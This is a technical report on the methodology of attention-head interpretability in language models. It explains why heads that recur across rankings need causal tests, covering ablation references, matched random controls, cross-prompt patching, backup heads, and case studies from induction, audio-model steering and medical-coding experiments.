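In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads gave at least 50 times as much attention to the token an induction head should copy as to a typical token. Only three of these 11 were in the top 30 of the general ranking. Removing the general ranking's top six heads reduced accuracy on an induction task from 3.7% to 2.1%, while removing three heads chosen for their attention patterns reduced it to 0.85%. Removing all 11 reduced it to zero. Accuracy started so low that it had little room to fall, but removing the three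 chosen heads still reduced it more than removing the top six.

Attention sinks are another common cause of recurrence. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. By Xu's criterion, between 54% and 78% of the heads in the three larger models were mainly first-token heads. A head whose attention doesn't depend on the text gets nearly the same attention score on every prompt, so if that score is high, the head will recur more reliably than one that responds to the content.

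Discarding every such head is risky too. L11H14 in Pythia-410M attends mainly to the first token, but it also has a strong induction pattern, and removing it alone halved accuracy on the induction task. The filter that Baherwani and colleagues used might throw out a head like this.

### Choices of reference

Every intervention compares the model with an altered version, but researchers haven't settled on a standard way to alter it. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that the details of ablation vary greatly between studies. Huang replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and didn't repeat the ranking with average outputs, so some of the measured damage may be an artefact of the zeros.

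The way prompts are corrupted can determine most of the heads that patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda patched heads in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. They corrupted the prompts in two ways, by replacing a token with a similar one and by adding random noise to the token's vector. They averaged over 300 prompts, but the two methods still found mostly different heads, with only L7H10 and L9H1 in common. Token replacement found four heads that earlier work had also identified.

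Alam's bias study has the same problem, though its reference is less obvious. Its score measures how strongly a head writes in a particular direction while the model generates an answer. The method selects heads that rank in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The original description doesn't make clear whether the direction should come from the final layer or from the head's own layer, so Alam tried both. With the direction from the head's own layer, scores from two halves of the data had a corrected correlation of 0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.96 in Llama. But the two directions led to sets of ten heads that had only two or three heads in common.

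A reconstruction that followed the paper's written procedure recovered only three of the ten heads in Alam's stored set for Qwen, because an earlier version of the code had used the final-layer direction. Correcting for this recovered seven, and only the saved average scores reproduced all ten. A researcher who followed the written procedure could therefore get a very repeatable list that mostly disagreed with the one Alam first tested.

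Alam also investigated what the scores were tracking. The scores correlated at −0.950 with a similar set that compared long and short answers and ignored fairness, and four other correlational checks also pointed to length. Alam then asked the same 60 questions with four instructions, including one that asked for a short sentence and one that asked for a detailed explanation. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the selected heads' score among the short answers, while the choice of instruction explained 64% across all the answers.

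It is still unknown whether the heads respond to unfairness itself or to group names. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the answer was labelled unfair if it named one of the groups and not otherwise, partly because the labelling rule looks for group names. Repeating the measurement can't settle the question, because unfairness and group names nearly always occur together in these answers.

Removing the selected heads didn't reduce unfairness in any valid test. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because the same code showed an effect when Alam removed heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way.

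### Two scores of the same attention

Das's study compared two scores computed from the same attention weights. Three audio language models listened to six people speaking in turn, and a question asked what one of them was talking about. Let M_qs be the share of a head's attention, measured at the last token of the prompt, that falls on speaker s when the question is about speaker q. The two scores are

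mass = (1/6) Σ_q M_qq

selectivity = (1/6) Σ_q (M_qq / Σ_s M_qs).

Mass is the share of a head's attention that goes to the right speaker, and selectivity is the right speaker's share of the head's attention to the audio. A head that always gives each speaker 10% of its attention has a mass of 0.10 and a selectivity of 0.17. A head that gives the right speaker 2% and the others 0.1% each has a mass of 0.02 and a selectivity of 0.80.

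Das took the top 100 heads by each score and tried to steer the model by forcing their attention towards a chosen speaker and away from the others. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model then described that speaker.

| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Steering by mass | Steering by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
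| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

Two random sets of 100 heads from Ultravox's 1,024 would share about ten, so the two scores agreed less on that model than chance would predict. Steering with the high-mass heads did worse than no steering (8.0%). In 69.7% of trials, the model's description matched none of the speakers.

When Das repeated the selectivity ranking in Ultravox on separate recordings, 94 of the top 100 heads were in the top 100 again. This ranking steered well, so it isn't an example of a stable ranking that fails. Das describes the overlap only as measurement precision and bases no causal claim on it. The steering results distinguish the two rankings.

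These results don't show that the mass score itself caused the failure in Ultravox. The high-mass heads were in layer 6 on average and the high-selectivity heads in layer 23, and Das had no random control at the shallower depth, so the difference in depth may explain the failure. In another of Das's comparisons, the gap nearly disappeared once depth was controlled. Within the high-selectivity set, the half that attended less to the audio steered better, at 85.0% against 64.7%. With the halves matched for depth, the figures were 68.7% and 67.7%.

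Das's data also allow a rough test of whether heads that recur across two rankings are more useful than heads that appear in one. The second ranking came from a text-only model on a written version of the task. In Ultravox, the 71 heads in both top 100s steered successfully in 95.0% of trials, compared with 91.7% for random sets of 71 heads from the audio top 100. Recurring heads also did slightly better in Qwen2-Audio (97.5% against 93.6%) but worse in SALMONN (77.5% against 86.4%). The test is weak because about 70% of the heads in each random set were also recurring heads, but it gives little reason to prefer heads merely because they recur.

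Attention scores can also find useful heads, as they did in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), though patching found somewhat better ones. The study used patching on a vision-language model with 1,152 heads and found 32 that help determine which panel of an image the model describes. Of these, 23 were in an earlier top 100 based on attention mass, where chance would predict about three. Patching the 32 heads moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for sets chosen by attention on the same task and about 2% at most for random heads.

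Das cites a clearer case of stability without a demonstrated effect on the task. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied directions in a model's activations instead of heads. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, using a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to describe both models' activations. Features specific to one version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with new seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control matched for size. A test with 100 pairs could miss a small effect, so this doesn't prove the features are irrelevant.

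### Random controls vary too

Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers helps with some of these errors, but a single random set is an unreliable baseline. If a researcher reuses the same set for every run, its peculiarities become another error that all the runs share.

In Das's tests on Ultravox, steering with a set of 29 heads succeeded in 38.3% of trials. Five random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as that set, ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%, a spread of 64.2 percentage points. With only one random set for comparison, the 29 heads could have looked far better or far worse than chance. In Qwen2-Audio, the spread across five random sets of 34 heads was only 2.5 points. Larger sets didn't reliably narrow the spread. Going from 29 to 71 heads narrowed it in Ultravox, but going from 34 to 66 widened it in Qwen2-Audio.

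Pythia 1B got 4.05% of an induction task right, but Xu found that removing one random set of heads raised its accuracy to 36.05%. Removing each of eight other sets from the same layers gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, with a range of 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tested several possible explanations but couldn't find a consistent mechanism. In OLMo 1B, removing any of the nine random sets changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

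Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one enough when the effect is small. That rule is hard to apply with only one set, because even a result near the baseline could be unusual. Results from random sets varied widely in Alam's tests of Qwen. The share of unfair answers was normally 0.762, but it ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 when random sets of ten heads were removed.

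Bootstrapping the test prompts doesn't capture the variation between random sets of heads, because every resample uses the same random heads. The researcher has to draw more sets to measure it. If the selected heads outperform all B random sets, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. With five sets it can't go below about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets.

Huang could use 1,000 sets because they needed no extra model runs. Each set's score was the average of five effects already measured by removing one head at a time. Das and Xu intervened on whole sets at once, which also captures interactions between heads and may be why their controls varied so much. A claim about removing a group of heads needs a comparison with random groups removed together, so Huang's comparison supports only claims about heads removed one at a time.

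### A check for each error

Each of these checks changes or inspects something that ordinary repeats leave alone.

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| The code removes the wrong thing | On a small model, confirm that it zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the output matrix, and that undoing the change restores the original output exactly. |
| The intervention is switched off | Confirm during the main run, not just beforehand, that the model's probabilities differ from normal. |
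| Compressed weights change the ranking | Rank the heads again at 16-bit precision. |
| The outcome is at its floor or ceiling | Report the model's normal accuracy, and rank by log-probability or logit difference. |
| The greedy answer exaggerates an effect | Measure the change in the whole probability distribution as well. |
| The outcome rewards broken text | Read a sample of outputs, and report unclassifiable answers separately. |
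| The heads matter for every task | Score them on other tasks the model can do, on ordinary text, and at positions where nothing relevant to the task is decided. |
| The heads are attention sinks | Measure attention to the first token, but ablate a head before discarding it. |
| The reference determines the list | Rank again with another reasonable replacement value, donor or direction, and report the overlap. |
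| The score follows a feature of the prompt | Change that feature deliberately while keeping the questions the same. |
| The random control is unusual | Draw at least 19 sets matched by layer, and report their full range. |

If correcting the code changes the list of heads, the earlier list was wrong. But using a different donor changes the question being tested, so both lists may be correct, and the researcher has to decide which question the claim is about.

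## Testing whether recurring heads cause the behaviour

A researcher may still find L14H10 in six of ten top-20 lists after checking the code, the outcome measure and the reference values. That makes the head worth testing, but the tests it passes determine what the researcher can claim about it.

### A ladder of claims

Huang ranks causal claims on five rungs, from correlation up to a mechanistic role. Quirke uses four tests: necessity, decodability, same-prompt repair and cross-prompt transfer. Three of the four tests match rungs in Huang's ranking.

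| Rung | Claim about L14H10 | Evidence | Quirke's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Its activity accompanies the behaviour | Attention weights, or another score that only observes | None |
| 2. Decodability | Its output contains information about the task | A linear probe that works on new prompts | Decodability |
| 3. Intervention effect | Changing it changes the answer | More damage on held-out examples than from ablating matched random heads | Necessity |
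| 4. Specific causal contribution | It matters more for this task than for others | The same ablation on other tasks | Necessity, if the damage is selective |
| 5. Mechanistic role | It carries out a named computation | Patching between prompts, and tests of what it reads | Cross-prompt transfer |

In same-prompt repair, the researcher ablates a head, restores its normal output on the same prompt, and measures what share of the damage disappears. This report does not treat it as a separate level of evidence. Restoring the output at every position undoes the ablation, so the share must be 1. Restoring it only at prompt positions, or only at answer positions, is more informative because the result indicates whether the model needs the head while processing the prompt or while producing the answer.

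The rungs rank claims by strength, but a head can meet a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. Ablating a head can change the answer even if a linear probe finds nothing in its output, and a probe can find information in the output of a head whose ablation doesn't change the answer. A successful transfer doesn't establish the claim on the fifth rung, because the head may only pass on the result of a computation that earlier components performed.

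### Where recurrence fits

Recurrence measures how repeatable the evidence is, but it can't turn observational evidence into causal evidence. L14H10's six appearances are already causal evidence if heads are scored by the damage caused by ablating them. If heads are scored by their attention to names, even ten appearances out of ten would be only observational evidence.

Saha Roy ran into this problem in a study of medical coding. An early version of the method scored each head by how closely its output pointed in a direction computed from the patient's correct diagnosis codes. *Characterize Then Distill* reports that head L27H17 reached the top 20 for 42 of 100 hospital notes, compared with 1.25 expected by chance. Saha Roy then measured how much each head affected the model's choice of a code's first letter. L27H17 ranked 128th of 1,600, and the only other head that recurred ranked 364th.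 A stricter correction for chance wouldn't have helped, because the recurrence was real but unrelated to the model's decision.

### The test sequence

For a head that has recurred, a reasonable order of tests is the following:

1. **Fix the heads.** Write down the list of heads, the claim, the outcome measure and the kind of ablation before running anything new. The 80 prompts that made L14H10 recur can't also confirm it.
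2. **Ablate them on held-out examples.** Remove each head alone, then the whole set together, and report the damage in nats.
3. **Compare them with many matched random sets.** Match at least 19 sets by layer, and remove them in the same way as the chosen heads.
4. **Test an unrelated task.** Use one that the model can do, and repeat the ablation at positions where it is deciding nothing relevant.
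5. **Patch them into other prompts.** Copy the heads' outputs from a source prompt into a target prompt with a different right answer, and see whether the model switches to the source's answer.
6. **Test what they read.** Block the heads' attention to the words that the claim mentions, and compare this with blocking the same number of other words. Then edit those words to find out which of their features matters.

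Steps 2 to 4 can take a claim to the fourth rung. If removing the recurring heads in step 3 does no more damage than removing random sets of heads, there is little reason to continue, unless other heads may be compensating for the removal.

Step 5 needs the most controls, and Quirke uses four. In the same-computation control, the source requires the same operation as the target but differs in wording or context. In the same-answer control, the source has the same answer string but requires a different operation. The third control patches the target's own outputs back into it, which should change nothing. The fourth applies a random change of equal size to measure the effect of the disturbance itself. Quirke also requires the model's top answer to change. In one experiment on Qwen, adding a direction found in head L14H15 raised the source answer by 0.222 nats but changed no answers on ten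 prompts where the model was already nearly undecided.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a failed ablation, because patching one head may have no effect if the computation needs two. The researcher therefore also needs a positive control, a case where a transferable state is known to exist and the same procedure succeeds in transferring it.

Compute time is rarely a good reason to skip these tests on models of this size. Quirke's whole study took roughly 60 to 80 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and the transfer tests took one or two hours for each combination of model and task.

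### Heads that fail to transfer

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral on arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a further control. The screen scored each head by

s_h = Δ_target(h) − max Δ_other(h),

where Δ is the fall in the right answer's log-probability under zero ablation. Subtracting the largest damage to any other task builds part of step 4 into the selection. Quirke then took the five best heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, removing the five damaged the target task clearly more than any other.

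One of the most promising cases was a clock-time task in which Qwen had to give the time some hours before or after a given time. Removing the top five heads worsened performance by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, L0H0, at prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with only 6% at answer positions. L0H0 therefore has nearly all its effect while the model processes the question, as we would expect if it helps the model decide whether to add or subtract.

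Quirke then copied L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, but the rise was 1.338 nats when the source used the same operation as the target. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including those of impossible answers. The patch had moved general context from one prompt to the other, and the result shows no effect specific to addition. L0H0 is in the first layer, so it can read only the tokens and their positions.

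The other heads and sets that acted at prompt positions also failed to transfer cleanly.

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, control +1.338 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
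| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | Controls moved about as much |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | Controls moved about as much |

Some heads act at answer positions instead. Restoring L23H12, the leading arithmetic head in Qwen, at answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at prompt positions repaired only 0.02 of it. The head looked specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probability. But when Quirke counted exact answers, ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.092 on arithmetic and by as much as 0.100 on other tasks, so it is also doubtful that this head reaches the fourth rung.

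Two positive controls tested whether the transfer method can work. The first used a function vector, a direction averaged from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the head patches also had to override an explicit request.

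For the second control, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one model, a single direction in the residual stream encoded whether to add or subtract. Changing it made the model perform the other operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random change of the same size. The other two models had no such direction, so they could not be used to test the method.

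Both controls changed the residual stream, and neither patched an attention head in a full-sized model against an explicit request. The method may therefore miss a transferable state in a head. Quirke accepts this and doesn't claim that such states are absent.

The evidence is also limited because only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task had the full set of transfer controls. Each task had 25 items in fixed templates, and most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals. So the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 shows that the change of operation gave no visible advantage, but it doesn't establish that the control moved the answer more.

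The study shows that a head can pass the tests of necessity, decodability and repair but fail the transfer test. It's much weaker evidence that heads never carry operations.

### Heads that carry a medical code

*Characterize Then Distill* got further with a different task. Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 in the prompt. It writes a code such as N18.9 one token at a time, so choosing the first letter, which stands for a broad clinical area called a chapter, is a single next-token prediction. Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the letter it wrote:

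margin = logit(letter written) − log Σ exp(logit of each other letter).

A head's importance is how much this margin falls under mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over the note. The study screened all 1,600 heads with a gradient approximation, then used exact ablation to measure about 48 of them at each decision. The data were 100 reasoning traces on the notes of 94 patients (the study counts each trace as a note).

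Saha Roy took the top 20 heads for each of 100 notes. If these were random draws from the 1,600 heads, each head would appear in 100 × 20/1,600 = 1.25 notes on average. After a Bonferroni correction, 41 heads recurred significantly more often than that. Reaching significance took only nine appearances, but L39H38 and L39H13 appeared for every note, and the ten most frequent heads accounted for 42% of all top-20 places.

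These counts don't separate heads that help choose a code from heads that affect the prediction of any letter. Saha Roy therefore repeated the measurement at 2,000 positions where the model was writing prose rather than a code, with a random letter as the target. There, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one, after a correction that should keep the false discovery rate to 5%. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters whether or not it is writing a code.

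The remedy was to rank heads by

I_c = I(decision) − I(nothing to decide).

When Saha Roy applied the same subtraction to two halves of the positions with nothing to decide, no head was significant. The ten heads with the highest uncorrected scores kept their ranks after the correction, so it was more useful for judging which effects concern the decision than for ranking the top heads. For the first letter, 429 heads still had a significant positive effect, though most of these effects were tiny.

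**Split-half agreement.** Saha Roy divided the patients into two random halves 200 times and ranked the heads on each half. For the first letter, the two halves typically shared seven of their top eight heads and 38 of their top 40. (The text gives eight of eight for every kind of decision, but the accompanying table has seven for this one.)

**Causal effect.** The next test copied the top heads' outputs into another patient's note, at a point where the model had written a different letter. Those notes favoured a different letter by a median of 8.7 nats. The score is

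recovery = (m_set − m_other) / (m_all − m_other),

where m is the margin for the original letter. It is m_other with no heads copied, m_set with the chosen heads and m_all with all 1,600. The table gives medians over notes, with random sets of equal size in brackets.

| Heads | Share of margin removed by ablation | Share restored in another patient's note |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.24 (0.00) | 0.16 (0.00) |
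| Top 8 | 0.62 (0.00) | 0.67 (0.00) |
| Top 40 | 1.24 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.04) |

A value above 1 in the middle column means that the model's preference reversed. The increase from 0.16 with three heads to 0.67 with eight suggests that the heads act together, so testing only the two that recurred in every note would have missed most of the effect.

Saha Roy ranked and tested the heads on the same notes, but the split-half results make it unlikely that this inflated the figures much. The random sets are too easy a comparison because they matched the top heads in number but not in layer, and none of the top 40 heads are in the first 12 layers. The eight lowest-ranked heads are a more informative comparison. Removing them strengthened the model's preference by 0.36 of the margin.

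The result also held under some changes to the prompt. Saha Roy generated new traces for 30 notes without the instruction to narrow down the options first, and the original top eight heads restored 0.66 of the decision. With a shortlist of about 1,550 codes instead of the full list, the new top eight restored only 0.47 and no longer included L39H38.

Two of the top eight heads, L26H36 and L28H21, attend strongly to the lines of the code list that begin with the chosen letter. Blocking their attention to those lines removed 33% and 70% of their effects, respectively, while blocking matched lines from other chapters removed none. Attention alone would have been misleading here, because the 16 lowest-ranked heads attended to the chosen chapter's lines almost as selectively as the top 16 but pushed the decision in the opposite direction.

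### What the medical-code study leaves open

The copied outputs come from the position where the model is about to write the letter, so they could restore the original letter even if the heads only pass on a choice the model has already made. For 36% of the codes, Saha Roy could get the model to name the right chapter earlier in its reasoning, a median of seven tokens before it wrote the letter. The eight heads that mattered most there included none of the top eight at the letter.

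This probably explains much of the contrast with Quirke. Saha Roy's patch succeeds if the heads carry the chosen letter. Quirke's patch succeeds only if a head carries an operation that the model then performs in another prompt, which is a stronger requirement. There is good evidence that the medical-code heads reach the fourth rung, but the claim that they choose the chapter remains unproved.

Saha Roy also didn't block what L39H38 reads, although this head had the largest effect on the first letter. The head puts 0.84 of its attention on the model's earlier reasoning, which could mean several things.

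A third open question concerns L30H11, which acts where a code diverges from a similar one that the model named earlier. Its whole effect depends on reading the earlier code, but perhaps not on which code it is. Replacing that code with filler lowered the margin by 1.02 nats on average, and replacing it with an unrelated code lowered it by 1.14. The study detected no difference between replacements, so the margin may have fallen because the edits disrupted the text. It is also too early to call L30H11 a head for rejecting alternatives. In a sample of 181 such decisions, the earlier code was a rejected alternative in only 35%, and in 55% the model had just been going through the list.

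Finally, the margin concerns the code the model wrote, whether or not it was right. The model's codes agreed poorly with the human coders' (an F1 score of 0.168, where 1 is perfect), so many of the decisions these heads carry are mistaken. Saha Roy found a similar structure in a second, related model, but with different heads.

### Backup heads and redundancy

A head can also matter without recurring. The best-known reason is that other heads compensate when a researcher removes it. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that when they ablated a name mover in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, backup name movers took over its function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model.

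Their toy model explains why an ablation score can't settle what such a component does. Let an output be y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals the input u, and ablate x by setting it to zero. The output stays the same in either of these cases:

- **Erasure:** f = −x. A later component always cancels x, so y is zero with or without it.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. Normally x supplies the whole output, and a backup supplies it when x is missing.

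In both cases x has an ablation score of exactly zero, although in the second it does all the work in a normal run.

In practice, compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 from the Hydra study, which leaves about 0.3 of the original effect visible. Partial compensation can still remove a head from the lists. In the earlier example of 1,024 heads, eight prompts per run and a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, a head needs an average of about 0.073 nats to reach the top 20. A head that contributes 0.10 nats would appear in about eight of ten lists. If backups replaced 0.7 of its contribution, its measured effect would be 0.03 nats and it would appear in about one.

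The backups are even harder to find, because removing one while the main heads still work changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation gave an AUC of 0.60, meaning that a random backup outranked a random other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring each head by how much its effect grew after the three main name movers were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

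Researchers still disagree about how models compensate for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute part of the compensation to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges what remains. They attribute another part to a few neurons that normally erase some of the head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is gone.

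*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. On this account, some heads are counterweights that push against the answer in proportion to how strongly other heads support it. Removing a supporting head also reduces this opposition, so net support for the answer falls less than expected. On the task with two names, all seven heads that fitted the paper's quantitative law were counterweights.

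The dispute affects which heads a researcher should look for. A dormant backup does little in a normal run, so its ablation score is near zero. A counterweight is always active, and its score is negative because removing it helps the answer. A list of the 20 highest scores leaves out both, so it's worth reporting the most negative heads too.

Redundancy among heads is common enough that researchers should plan for it. Kadem and Zheng describe a study of a translation model in which only 17 of 48 heads caused a substantial drop in quality when removed alone. The study's researchers then removed the least important heads one at a time, rescoring the remaining heads after each removal in case they had started to compensate. The pruned model needed only 21% of the original attention parameters and translated almost as well. If the researchers had ranked the heads only once, they would have missed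 any head that became important as others were removed.

Testing every pair of heads would find many of these dependencies, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. Removing the heads already found and scoring all the others again takes less compute, because it needs only one more pass through the model's heads. Patching head outputs from a clean prompt into a corrupted one can also reveal a redundant head.

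### Heads that act only on some inputs

The other common reason a head may fail to recur is that it doesn't matter for most of the prompts. In the medical-code study, L30H11 ranked second of 1,600 heads for distinguishing a code from a similar one named earlier, but 1,500th for choosing the first letter. A study that scored only first letters would have missed it. The same can happen when different templates activate different circuits.

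Averaging can hide such a head even when the right prompts are present. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.5 nats on one prompt in ten and none on the others. Of the same eight-prompt runs as before, 43% include no prompt where the head has an effect, and it appears in about a third of the lists. A head with a steady effect of 0.1 nats appears in about 80% of them, although its effect is only a fifth as large on the prompts where the first head acts.

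A researcher who suspects this can check the table of scores for each prompt. A few high-scoring prompts may share a feature, such as a repeated name, which the researcher can then test on new prompts with and without it. Ranking heads separately for each input takes a lot of data. Saha Roy tried this for individual notes. For the first letter, with a median of 19 decisions per note, a note's own top eight heads restored 0.45 of the decision in another note, compared with 0.67 for the heads chosen across all notes. For later characters, with about 70 decisions per note, the note's own heads restored more, 0.59 against 0.48, but Saha Roy had chosen and tested them on the same decisions.

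## Judging and wording claims about recurring heads

"L14H10 recurred in six of ten runs" can describe strong evidence or almost none. Five questions usually settle which:

1. What varied between the runs: the prompts, their template, the donors, the trained model, or only a random seed that changed nothing?
2. How many independent examples went into each list, and how many into all the lists together?
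3. How much recurrence would chance produce, allowing for layers and for heads that rank high on any task?
4. Did the researchers then intervene on the heads, using examples that had played no part in choosing them?
5. Does the wording claim more than the other four answers support?

Published studies are often strong on some of these questions and weak on others, so one weak answer is not a reason to dismiss the whole study.

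### Seeds that repeat one prompt

Li and colleagues used the word "seed" for two very different kinds of repeat. They gave Pythia-410M a list of 200 Bs and Cs followed by 50 As, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is right. They measured how much the model's preference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, then searched for a small set of heads that accounted for the change. They did this separately for four ways of ordering the symbols.

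Three of the orderings follow a fixed rule, such as putting all the Bs first. Each rule gives one prompt per count, and the model's weights never change, so all five seeds ran the same search on the same two prompts. The five identical sets of heads show only that the code is repeatable. Li and colleagues point this out, but a reader who saw only the Jaccard index of 1.000 in their table could easily mistake it for strong stability. The separate evaluation batches have the same weakness, because for these orderings they repeat the prompts used to select the heads.

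In the remaining ordering, the seed shuffles the Bs and Cs, so each seed gives 48 new prompts per count. The study lists the heads for three of the five seeds. These sets contain eight, seven and six heads, and their pairwise Jaccard indices are 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7. Five heads appear in all three sets. If each search had drawn the same number of heads from each layer at random, the average would be about 0.03. The recurrence is far above chance, but it covers one template in which only the order of two letters changes.

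Li and colleagues also ran a permutation test that accounts for the selection procedure. They randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts and reran the whole procedure, doing this 99 times. No rerun gave an effect as large as the one from the real labels, so p = 0.01, the smallest value 99 reruns allow. They could run the test only on the shuffled prompts, because it needs many different pairs.

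The intervention evidence is stronger than the stability evidence. Intervening on heads chosen at counts of 50 and 150 also removed 61% to 84% of the effect at other pairs of counts. Removing eight heads lowered accuracy on written reports, even though the search that found them used only symbolic yes/no prompts. However, both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so these heads might weigh the evidence or might only help write the answer. Li and colleagues leave that open and claim "causal influence", which their results support.

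### More models, more pairs

Retraining a model is a much bigger change than reshuffling its prompts, and it makes head indices hard to compare. Xu trained a small transformer (eight layers, 16 heads per layer) six times, each time from different random starting weights. The training text included a code word that the model had to recall later. In each model, Xu picked the four to six heads whose outputs changed most sharply in variety during training.

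L7H13 was among the picks in three models. Xu describes this as three of five, leaving out a model that had no picks in its late layers. Xu also reports that sharing between models grew as the number of models rose from two to four to six, and suggests that L7H13 recurs across training runs more often than it would by chance.

But the number of model pairs that could share a head also grew, from 1 to 6 to 15. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so a pick is equally likely to have any of the 16 indices. If two models have a and b picks in the same layer, they share ab/16 heads on average by chance. Adding this up over layers and pairs gives the chance level in the last column of the table.

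| Models | Pairs | Shared heads, added over pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 5.1 |

The models share almost exactly as many heads as expected by chance. About 0.45 heads would also be expected to appear in three or more models by chance, so finding one such head, L7H13, is no reason to think it is special.

Xu's ablations are good evidence that the heads picked in a model matter to that model's accuracy. Removing a model's own picks lowered its accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15 in one model and from 0.68 to 0.37 in another, with clear drops in the other four. Removing late-layer heads picked in other models had almost no effect when none of them were also among the model's own picks. The effect can depend on the stage of training, though. In one model, removing the picks lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.22 at step 4,000, but only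 from 0.998 to 0.992 at step 10,000. A claim about these heads should therefore include which saved copy of the model was tested.

Xu also calls four first-layer heads (L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15) a near-universal basis for retrieval. They were picked in one model and also mattered in four of the other five. Since head indices are arbitrary, removing a different set of four first-layer heads should do similar damage in those models on average. Finding out whether these four stand out requires removing other such sets as a control.

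The same kind of head recurs in all six models. In each one, the selected heads attended strongly from the question back to the code word. "Each model developed heads that attend back to the code word" summarizes the six models better than any statement about L7H13.

The same issue affects any average over training seeds. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer, with four layers of four heads, that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. If retrained copies started from different weights, averaging importance by head index would tend to make every head in a layer look moderately important, even if each copy relied on only one head in that layer. The average would mean more if the copies differed only in the order of the training data, so readers need to know whether the seed changed the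 initial weights or the data order.

Rai and Ganguly also compared their six-head circuit with random sets of six from the same 16 heads. It recovered 97.3% of the full model's AUC, which put it at the 96th percentile. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so roughly 320 sets probably do at least as well. The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would recover at least half of any model's AUC. The comparison supports the claim that these six heads are enough for most of the performance, but not that they are "the computational circuit responsible" for classification, since many other sets may be just as good.

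### Agreement on the same questions

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its working before answering. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* looked for heads that carry the benefit of this working in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each of 32 word problems, the researchers copied head outputs from a run with working into a run where the model answered directly. They ranked the heads by how closely the patched model's whole probability distribution matched the run with working, and separately by how much of the right answer's lead the patch restored.

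For the same question, the two rankings selected sets of heads with a mean Jaccard index of 0.564. Both rankings used the same patched runs, so this agreement shows only that the list doesn't depend heavily on which measure the researchers chose. They also changed the donor by taking the working from a different question. For the ranking by the right answer's lead, the overlap with the original selection was then 0.442.

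The study calls these overlaps "consistent with" a recurring structure that supports reasoning. That is true but weak. An observation favours an explanation only if it would be less likely under the alternatives, and the same overlaps could arise from heads that affect almost any answer the model gives.

Recurrence across the 32 questions is more relevant. L14H10, a real head unrelated to the invented example of the same name, was one of the heads that recurred often. But layer 14 was the most frequently selected layer even in a control that patched in random numbers, so some of this head's recurrence may reflect that layer's general sensitivity.

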